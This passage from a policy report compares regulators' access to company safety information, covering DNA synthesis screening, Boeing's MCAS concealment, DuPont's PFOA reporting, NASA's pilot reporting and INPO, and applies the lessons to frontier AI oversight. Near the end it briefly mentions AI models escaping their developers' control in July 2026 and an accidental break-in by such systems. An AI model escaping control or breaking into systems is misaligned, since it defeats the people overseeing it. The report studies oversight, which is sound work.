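Compulsory supervision replaced the voluntary programme. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve, and Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch. By 2010 every broker-dealer still using its own models to calculate capital belonged to a group supervised by a banking regulator.

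### How DNA suppliers screen orders

Researchers routinely order custom DNA from specialist companies. Suppliers that screen orders compare the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. If something looks wrong, they can ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

Interest in screening orders for synthetic DNA grew after scientists used it to make poliovirus in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how, in the mid-2000s, private organisations began developing screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily. Many of the larger suppliers later joined an industry consortium whose members agree to follow a common screening protocol.

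The Biden administration tried to extend this with the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) from the White House science office, OSTP, which was meant to "encourage" suppliers to screen. Anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. But the suppliers attested to their own compliance, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

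A government cannot count the suppliers that screen under a voluntary system, because suppliers have no general duty to tell it that they exist or how they handle orders, and many are abroad. A supplier that says it screens may still do so poorly, for example by checking sequences but not customers, or by using software that performs badly.

Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) explains that the funder also wants public information to remain vague enough that a malicious buyer cannot easily tell which suppliers are lax. That is a good reason not to publish a list of suppliers that fail to screen, but it is not a reason to keep the list from the government.

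### The DNA rules of 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a replacement policy, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes the main changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers rather than rely on their own assurances. A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

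The government should then have independent knowledge of the suppliers that seek certification. It will still know little about the others, because the policy does not bind privately funded buyers, and a supplier that sells only to them has little commercial reason to pay for screening. A future president could also withdraw the policy.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress would go further. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen, with audits and adversarial tests, according to Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The House bill, H.R. 10197, is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Unpassed bills lapse when the Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce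 them.

Unusually, much of the industry wants these rules. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening and record-keeping, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers that already screen pay for it while less careful competitors don't, and a law would remove that disadvantage. Lawmakers should be careful about letting these suppliers write the details, though their commercial interest doesn't make them wrong. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture among the policy's challenges. She also suggests that if America makes screening a condition of selling there, foreign suppliers may adopt it without a treaty. Britain, the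 European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

### Who stayed out?

Most nanomaterial companies stayed out of the EPA's voluntary programme, and the agency could not tell whether they had the most dangerous products. Staying out was weak evidence of danger, since a small firm with a harmless coating might not have bothered to take part. The companies that did come forward for testing mainly made carbon nanotubes, which the EPA already treated as new chemicals and could therefore review before manufacture. The programme attracted the fewest testing commitments for existing chemicals, where the agency most needed volunteers because its compulsory powers were weakest.

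The DNA suppliers most worth knowing about are almost certainly among those outside the voluntary system, because the danger comes from suppliers that do not screen. A government would learn more from a short list of them than from detailed reports by a hundred suppliers that screen.

By contrast, all five investment banks joined the SEC's programme, so it covered every firm the SEC had set out to supervise. The SEC's inspector general warned, however, that other large firms still had no group-wide supervisor. Bear Stearns and Lehman were both in the programme when they collapsed.

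Frontier AI currently looks more like the banks than like nanomaterials, since CAISI has agreements with the leading American developers. The closest equivalent to the Lehman problem would be a developer that submits every model for testing but withholds its worst internal results. Signing up more developers would not help CAISI find those results.

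## What did Boeing and DuPont keep from regulators despite legal duties?

No American airline could fly Boeing's 737 MAX until the government approved it, and DuPont had a legal duty to report evidence that its chemicals might be dangerous. Neither company could lawfully opt out the way most nanomaterial makers had. But both controlled the evidence, and regulators learned about important parts of it only after a MAX had crashed or, in DuPont's case, after a lawyer had sued the company.

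### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of checking a new aircraft to the manufacturer, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Some Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives, confirm on the FAA's behalf that a design meets its rules. Delegation gives the FAA expertise it would struggle to hire, because the people who build an aircraft usually understand it best, but the representatives still work for Boeing.

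In 2016, while Boeing was getting the MAX certified, it surveyed its representatives. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, but these figures come from Boeing's own survey. An international panel of technical experts also found "undue pressures" on the representatives, according to AIN's (2019) account of the panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA itself commissioned that review, according to Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019).

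At the FAA, one group decides whether a new aircraft meets airworthiness standards, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much training its pilots need. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Boeing states that these groups had different staff and managers, and that Boeing used separate teams to deal with them.

### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which saved fuel but changed how the aircraft handled. Its nose tended to pitch up in sharp, high-speed turns, which are part of certification tests but not normally of passenger flights. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. The software automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

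MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down when the plane was flying normally.

MCAS pushed the nose of Lion Air Flight 610 down more than 20 times before the plane crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times during the six-minute flight of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

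The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault the day before it crashed. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

### Who knew that MCAS had changed?

Boeing wanted the FAA to require only "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete on a tablet in a few hours, instead of training in a flight simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft, with an option on 191 more, so Boeing could have lost nearly $400 million.

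The table combines the House committee's findings with the facts that Boeing accepted in its agreement with the Justice Department.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". | The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. |
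| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. | An authorised representative agreed to the plan. The committee has no evidence that the FAA heard about it. |
| June 2015 | Boeing briefed the Aircraft Evaluation Group. | The group learned that MCAS could activate only in the high-speed turn. |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. | The officials who agreed to the omission did not know about the redesign. |
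| August 2016 | Boeing's chief technical pilot celebrated the FAA's provisional decision to require only Level B training. | The Aircraft Evaluation Group made the decision without knowing that MCAS had changed. |
| November 2016 | The chief technical pilot noticed MCAS working at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". | He did not correct the group's mistake. Boeing asked it to delete MCAS from its training report. |

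After the redesign, MCAS could activate at almost any speed the aircraft normally flew, including around takeoff and landing. The evaluation group had agreed to leave MCAS out of the training report because it believed pilots would never encounter the system on an ordinary flight. The final report, in July 2017, required only Level B training and did not mention MCAS.

Boeing did tell the FAA's airworthiness staff about the wider speed range, but the FAA staff deciding on pilot training did not have that information. The FAA could have discovered the discrepancy if the two groups had compared what they knew, and the House committee blamed poor communication between the agency's offices.

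Even the airworthiness staff may not have understood how important the change was. The technical review found that too few FAA specialists had worked on the new design and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, according to Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*. The review also found that the certification documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function, Shepardson and Freed report. Staff who saw MCAS only in pieces would have had trouble judging what it could do.

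Boeing's chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, told House investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He was therefore unaware of some of what the FAA did not know, and a duty to disclose what he knew would not have revealed it.

Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react to such a problem within four seconds. The 10-second test result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives at the company knew about it. Boeing told the committee it had found no record of sharing those documents with the FAA, and said it was not required to. The committee called the omission "inexcusable" but agreed that no rule had required Boeing to share them, even though approval was compulsory.

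Some representatives noticed the danger. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight. Boeing colleagues dismissed the 2016 concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA. Some proposals would place government employees inside AI companies as evaluators, who would at least not work for the company they evaluate.

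### What Boeing admitted and what is still disputed

Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had conspired to defraud the Aircraft Evaluation Group, and accepted legal responsibility for their conduct. It also admitted that the deception continued after the Lion Air crash. One of the pilots falsely told the FAA that he had not known about the wider speed range. He also caused Boeing to give the agency a misleading presentation, in which the company said the two sides had agreed to remove MCAS from the training report but did not mention that the FAA had lacked relevant information.

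Prosecutors and the House committee disagreed about how widespread the problem was. The prosecutors wrote that the misconduct was not pervasive, that senior management had not facilitated it, and that other employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the redesign. The committee described a "culture of concealment". Its evidence included Boeing's handling of an alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing found in August 2017 that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, but planned to wait until 2020 to fix it. It had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the Lion Air crash, and acknowledged the fault only after the crash.

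The two accounts can be reconciled because prosecutors described one crime, while the committee also counted omissions that broke no law. It is still unclear whether Boeing coordinated the MCAS redesign with its request, hours later, to leave the system out of the manual. Boeing has admitted to a deception, but no individual has been convicted of it. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud charges in 2022.

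### The reform law and the criminal case

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires airliner manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, and of any failures the manufacturers expect to be hazardous or catastrophic. This duty would probably cover the 10-second test. The law also gives the FAA a say in which company employees may act on the agency's behalf, and lets it penalise managers who interfere with them. But the manufacturer still first judges which failures are serious enough to report.

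Boeing owed about $2.5 billion under the 2021 agreement. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, including money Boeing had already paid them, and $500 million was compensation for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing estimated it had saved because the FAA did not require simulator training.

A penalty equal to the gain deters a company only if it is certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught is one in four, the penalty must be four times the gain, or about $974 million in Boeing's case, to cancel the expected profit from cheating. Sentencing guidelines allowed prosecutors to seek at most twice the gain. Boeing lost far more than the criminal penalty, but mainly because of the crashes. If the sensors had not failed, it would probably have kept its savings.

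The U.S. Department of Justice later found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected that deal in December 2024. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute in exchange for Boeing paying or investing another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

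The judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. In The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the families' lawyer writes that the judge considered the agreement contrary to the public interest but found no legal basis to block it. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled against the families on 31 March. It declined to rehear the case in May, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

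### DuPont's duty to report

Under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately inform the EPA if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty does not apply if the company knows that the EPA already has the information. The company is the first to decide whether a finding meets the reporting standard, and the EPA can challenge that decision only if it learns of the finding.

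DuPont had used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) for Teflon products since 1951 at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. The body takes more than four years to get rid of half its PFOA. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reported that 95% of Americans tested had the chemical in their blood.

The timeline below comes mainly from a memo on the settlement that the EPA (2013) later posted online.

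| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1981 | DuPont obtained evidence that PFOA had passed from pregnant workers to their babies. |
| 1987 | DuPont learned that tap water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than its own guideline allowed. It confirmed this in 1988 and 1991. |
| October 1996 | DuPont settled past reporting violations under an EPA amnesty programme. |
| May–June 1997 | The EPA asked for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's waste permit. DuPont replied but left out the 1981 findings. |
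| March 2001 | Robert Bilott, a lawyer in a class action against DuPont, sent the EPA company documents that revealed the findings about babies and tap water. |
| July 2004 | The EPA filed its first complaint. |
| September 2004 | Bilott sent the EPA blood test results for 12 people living near the plant, which DuPont had received by early August. |
| December 2004 | The EPA filed a second complaint, over the blood tests. DuPont began handing over 41 boxes of documents. |
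| December 2005 | DuPont settled for $10.25 million and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. |

DuPont admitted no liability. A spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from the EPA (*DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*, 2005). DuPont was prepared to argue that the 1981 findings merely confirmed animal results it had already submitted. The EPA replied that it had never had human data on the question.

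DuPont's interpretation is hardest to accept for 1997, because the EPA had asked directly for toxicological information and the company sent only some of it. DuPont contested that allegation too, and an administrative judge declined to rule for either side without a hearing.

The amnesty appears to be the one mentioned earlier, under which companies produced 11,000 studies. DuPont took part, but the EPA still did not receive the 1981 findings. The programme also weakened the EPA's later case over the drinking water. The judge had "great difficulty making sense" of the amnesty paperwork, and the agency feared it had accidentally waived its right to a penalty. Amnesties can still be worthwhile, but the regulator needs to be clear about what it is forgiving.

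### Why was the penalty so small?

The EPA could in theory have sought up to $25,000 a day for the 1981 findings, rising to $27,500 from 1997, for a total of $183.8 million over 7,204 days. The settlement covered that allegation and seven others for less than 6% of that amount. But the EPA could easily have done worse in court, as the table shows. The agency calculated the table's first three amounts, and the fourth follows from them.

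| If the judge had decided that... | Maximum penalty for the 1981 findings |
|---|---|
| the EPA was right on every point | $183.8 million |
| DuPont's silence had not "directly disrupted" the EPA's work | $6.1 million |
| only the five years before the complaint counted | $16.6 million |
| DuPont was right on both of those points | About $0.55 million |
| the five-year time limit barred the claim entirely | Nothing |

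The settlement was therefore reasonable given the law, but the law was poorly suited to punishing concealment. Under a five-year limit, a company that hides a finding for 20 years could owe no more than one that hides it for five, and might owe nothing.

The EPA also decided it did not need to increase the penalty to recover DuPont's economic benefit, because its method for calculating the benefit from reporting violations gave a figure much less than $10.25 million. The method apparently did not count what DuPont earned from products made with PFOA while the agency lacked the data. The EPA would have needed those earnings to judge whether DuPont had profited from withholding the data.

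The EPA (2005) called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental statute. In its settlement memo, the agency also wrote that companies had reported significantly more information since the first complaint, which suggests that enforcement had some effect on the wider industry. But the agency gave no figures and was defending its own settlement. DuPont's alleged failure to report the 12 blood tests came within about two months of that complaint, so being sued had not obviously made the company more careful.

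### What the FAA and the EPA were missing

The EPA had asked DuPont for toxicological data and had scientists who could recognise the importance of the 1981 findings, but it had no way of noticing that DuPont's answer was incomplete. Bilott could find the missing information because his lawsuit gave him access to DuPont's internal documents. Litigation over Study 329 similarly exposed what a drug company's published article had left out. But a lawsuit usually starts only when someone suspects harm, and Bilott wrote to the EPA almost 20 years after DuPont's findings about pregnant workers.

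The FAA had a closer view of Boeing than the EPA had of DuPont, and its staff could have asked more questions about MCAS. It needed more specialists who understood the whole system, and managers who would listen to them. The House committee found cases where FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. In a 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns. More test data from Boeing would have helped only if the FAA had been willing to act on it.

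## When has voluntary disclosure worked?

American pilots and air traffic controllers have been reporting their own mistakes to NASA since 1976. Nuclear power companies have let experts from their own industry inspect their plants since shortly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Both voluntary schemes have alerted people to dangers in time to fix them. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also relied on companies' promises, but its members did not cut their pollution faster than companies that stayed out.

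### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their landing clearance on the way to an airport near Washington, and the plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. A few weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to share the warning with TWA. AOPA, a pilots' association, reports that United had also told the FAA that the wording of clearances confused its crews, and the agency said it did not know what to do with the information.

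The FAA started its own reporting programme in April 1975 and received no reports in six months. Pilots knew that the agency could fine them or suspend their licences. According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), they also believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they supplied for an earlier study of near-collisions. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports. NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* credits the FAA with quickly recognising that its role as an enforcer would put people off reporting.

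The FAA therefore asked NASA, which studies aviation safety but cannot punish pilots, to run a new version called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above the altitude a controller assigned. She fills in a form with a detachable strip for her name and contact details. NASA first screens the report and, if it describes a crime or an accident, passes it to the authorities with her name attached. Otherwise, an analyst reads the report and may phone her for more details. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it to her without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA without naming her.

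The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives the pilot two protections. The agency cannot use her report as evidence against her. If it learns about her mistake from somebody else, it may still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The mistake was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she was unfit to fly.
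- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She sent NASA a report within 10 days of the mistake, or of when she should have noticed it.

Originally, one report protected everyone involved in an incident from penalties. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing this protection. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. But a congressman found that about 28% of the blocked actions had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. The two sides compromised by protecting only the person who files the report. The system has run on these narrower terms for more than 40 years, so people evidently do not need complete immunity to report.

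### What the reports can and cannot show

The reporting system is good at finding hazards that somebody can check and fix. In 1979, its alerts led to the resurfacing of a major airport runway that was dangerously slippery when wet and to the correction of out-of-date charts. The system also collects evidence about human error, which accounted for more than 11,000 of the first 16,000 reports. Many of these mistakes caused no damage, so accident investigators would never have heard of them.

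But the number of reports cannot show how common a hazard is. Bond complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. That airline would file more reports than a competitor whose pilots made just as many mistakes.

Most incidents also go unreported. The system's managers looked at about 3,300 cases from 1978 in which the FAA had asked whether anyone had reported a particular incident. They found a matching report for only 175, or about 5%. If that share rose to 10%, reports would double even though flying was no more dangerous. Researchers cannot easily correct for this, because the share probably varies with the type of mistake and how much trouble the pilot expects.

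NASA's reporting system is voluntary, but airlines do not control what people report to it. A pilot can report a problem that her employer would rather keep quiet. The system also supplements compulsory reporting, since filing with NASA does not excuse anyone from reports that other rules require.

### How nuclear companies inspect each other

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's safety rules was not enough and recommended that the nuclear industry "set and police its own standards of excellence". Power companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

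INPO's inspectors visited each plant about once every 17 months, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). They compare the plant with standards stricter than the law, and INPO then gives it a rating that chief executives across the industry see. Executives also run INPO. Its board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies at the time of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. An executive with a badly rated plant therefore has to face people whose own businesses would suffer if that plant had an accident.

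A poor evaluation can also be expensive. INPO sends its reports to a utility-sponsored insurer that covers property damage and the cost of replacement power. Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has twice shared its assessment of a plant with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency that can shut plants down, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered recommending a body like INPO for oil companies. Its co-chairman said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

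American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the companies also gained decades of experience and faced government inspections throughout, and there are no non-members to compare them with. They also had a financial reason to improve, since even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

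### The price of INPO's secrecy

INPO does not publish its evaluations. The NRC's inspectors may read them at the plants, but in 1991 the agency's policy barred them from taking copies or basing regulatory action on them. Until August 1990, the inspectors could largely decide whether to read the reports. A House subcommittee had complained that the NRC granted a full-power licence to the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire without reviewing some of INPO's safety reports on it.

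GAO also found that INPO's private warnings sometimes replaced public ones. About 12 times in two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public notice about a possible safety problem because INPO had already told the industry. One case involved wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. Companies still had to report such events to the NRC, which published the reports. The public could therefore learn what had happened at each plant, but not that the NRC thought other plants might have the same problem. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had done.

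INPO's officials replied that publicity would make companies less frank and encourage them to aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence. This is plausible, and secrecy is easier to accept in an industry where the government has its own inspectors at every plant and a legal right to be told about serious events.

A successful voluntary scheme can weaken the government oversight that helps make it work. The NRC cut its special team inspections from ten plants in 1981 to between three and six a year because INPO had begun doing something similar. In 2026 Nieh defended plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. At the time, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Several others said they might join, and many prospective reactor developers still have only paper designs. But an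 adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing what oversight the NRC would create.

### Did Responsible Care reduce pollution?

The American chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside the company had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had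 never expelled a member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with that expected from a facility of the same size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program.

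Members also improved more slowly than non-members in one set of statistical models. In another set, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, membership had no statistically significant effect. That second test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but they were more confident that it had not helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could have truthfully reported a large reduction that had nothing to do with Responsible Care.

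Companies may have joined because they expected trouble cutting pollution, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Dow Chemical, for example, might join because of local pressure on a plant in New Jersey. That pressure should not directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana, so the Louisiana plant gives a fairer test of what membership does. This method assumes that Dow does not transfer cleaner technology from one plant to the other. On average, members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable plants. In some estimates, membership raised toxic air pollution, relative to a plant's size, by 7% to 9%.

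Both studies used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database to which companies must report their emissions by law. Neither would have been possible with only what members told their trade association. The results apply only to the programme's original form. The programme introduced outside certification in 2002, and one of its executives said it had replaced its old codes, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

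### When companies keep their promises

Some companies do follow through on a promise to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep such a promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. One plausible explanation is that companies lose interest in a promise made to escape a particular penalty once the danger has passed, but have to keep up the effort if they expect regular inspections.

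Facilities with poor compliance records were much less likely to keep their promises. A related study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), found that companies improved after they reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves. But an earlier version of the paper found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean records. Voluntary schemes may therefore work best for companies that already have good compliance records.

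Inspections may do less to get companies to disclose violations in the first place. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that had disclosed a violation to the EPA with 551 that had been caught, and found no evidence that inspections or enforcement made disclosure more likely. Companies also tended to disclose reporting violations rather than more serious violations of emissions limits or permits.

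### Do the same conditions exist in AI?

Four conditions recur in the successful schemes, although not every scheme meets all of them.

| Condition | Pilots' reporting system | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent recipient | NASA, which cannot punish pilots | An industry body, though government inspectors can read its reports | The industry's own trade association |
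| Protection for those who report | Anonymity and a limited waiver of penalties | Confidentiality | Members faced no real penalties anyway |
| Inspection | The FAA polices pilots separately | INPO and the NRC both inspect plants | None by outsiders |
| Credible threat | The FAA can fine pilots or suspend their licences | The NRC can shut a plant | The association could expel members but never did |

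Three schemes are too few to prove that any of these conditions is essential. INPO seems to have managed without a fully independent recipient, perhaps because its inspections were thorough. But the comparison helps show what AI oversight lacks.

CAISI cannot punish developers, just as NASA cannot punish pilots. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026. The FAA promises not to use a report against the person who made it, but NIST's public descriptions of CAISI's agreements do not mention a similar promise. Anonymity would also be difficult to arrange, because NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, while so few companies build frontier models that a description of the model might reveal its developer.

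Inspection is probably the biggest gap, because CAISI has no right to visit a company or read its test records. INPO is voluntary too, but a member that left would still have had to admit the NRC's inspectors.

The government has shown that it can force a leading model off the market, so developers have reason to take the threat of regulation seriously. But that threat is a poor substitute for the NRC's power over a plant, because the government has not published what a developer must do to keep its model on the market. A company has little reason to be more open if it cannot tell whether openness will help.

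Competition makes companies less willing to share safety information and accept inspections. King and Lenox point out that regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, so one company could help another run its reactor without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, so sharing a safety warning may help a rival, and a long inspection could let a competitor release its model first. Developers might accept that delay only if their rivals had to accept it too.

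Frontier AI has one advantage over the chemical industry, since a handful of companies can reach an agreement more easily than 160. AI companies also share a reputation to some extent, because a serious accident at one could bring stricter rules for all. OpenAI's disclosure of its models' escape in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which is the kind of influence INPO's founders hoped companies would have on each other. But the reactor start-ups show that newcomers may not feel they share an interest in protecting the industry's reputation, and an AI company that declines to join a safety scheme can still sell its models.

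### Would penalties make companies publish less?

AI companies can argue that they would publish fewer incidents if publishing them led to penalties. The FAA's failed programme is good evidence for this, since pilots sent no reports to an agency that might punish them. A developer that expects a fine for any incident it finds also has less reason to search its records.

The effect depends on how likely outsiders are to discover a hidden incident. Suppose publishing an incident costs a developer $5 million in lost business, and the government would fine it another $10 million. If a hidden incident has a 10% chance of being discovered, the developer saves money by hiding it unless getting caught would cost more than $150 million. If the government waives the fine for companies that disclose, that figure falls to $50 million. With a 50% chance of discovery, the figures are $30 million and $10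 million. The companies' argument is therefore strongest for incidents inside their own systems, which outsiders are least likely to find.

But this argument supports waiving only some penalties. The FAA's waiver covers honest mistakes that a pilot reports within days, and excludes crimes and accidents. Under a similar rule for AI, the government could spare a developer that promptly reported an accidental break-in and punish one that hid it. Like the EPA's amnesty for chemical companies, such a waiver would benefit developers only if the government could otherwise punish them. Companies that fear bad publicity could report privately, as pilots do, and the recipient could publish the lessons without names where possible.

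## What would give governments independent knowledge of AI risks?

To learn about AI risks independently, a government needs a legal right to see companies' records and test their models, and staff who know what to look for. The European Commission has had that right since 2 August 2026. The frontier AI laws in California and New York mainly produce reports that the companies write. Three proposals in Congress would go further.

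The table ranks eight instruments from weakest to strongest. It shows how each would apply to Tern, the fictional model whose company left a worrying round of virus tests out of its conclusion, if the government had no other instrument.

| Instrument | What the government would have | What the company could still conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Register of developers | The company's name | That Tern exists |
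| Compulsory notice of new models | Knowledge that Tern exists | How Tern behaves |
| Incident reporting with deadlines | The company's conclusion about each incident it reports | Incidents it missed or judged too minor, and all its virus tests |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Perhaps some underlying data, if an employee comes forward | Anything its staff do not notice or dare not report |
| Power to demand underlying data | The records it asks for, and the power to ask again | Tests the agency does not know about |
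| Government testing | Results of its own tests | The company's own results, and later changes to Tern |
| Inspectors inside the company | Underlying data, and news of changes as they happen | Work that staff deliberately keep from the inspectors |
| Power to delay release | No new knowledge, but a way to make the company answer questions | Anything nobody asks about |

### Registers and notices

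New York's register covers developers but not their models. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before anyone can buy it. But a developer that gets the same abilities with less computation can stay below this threshold.

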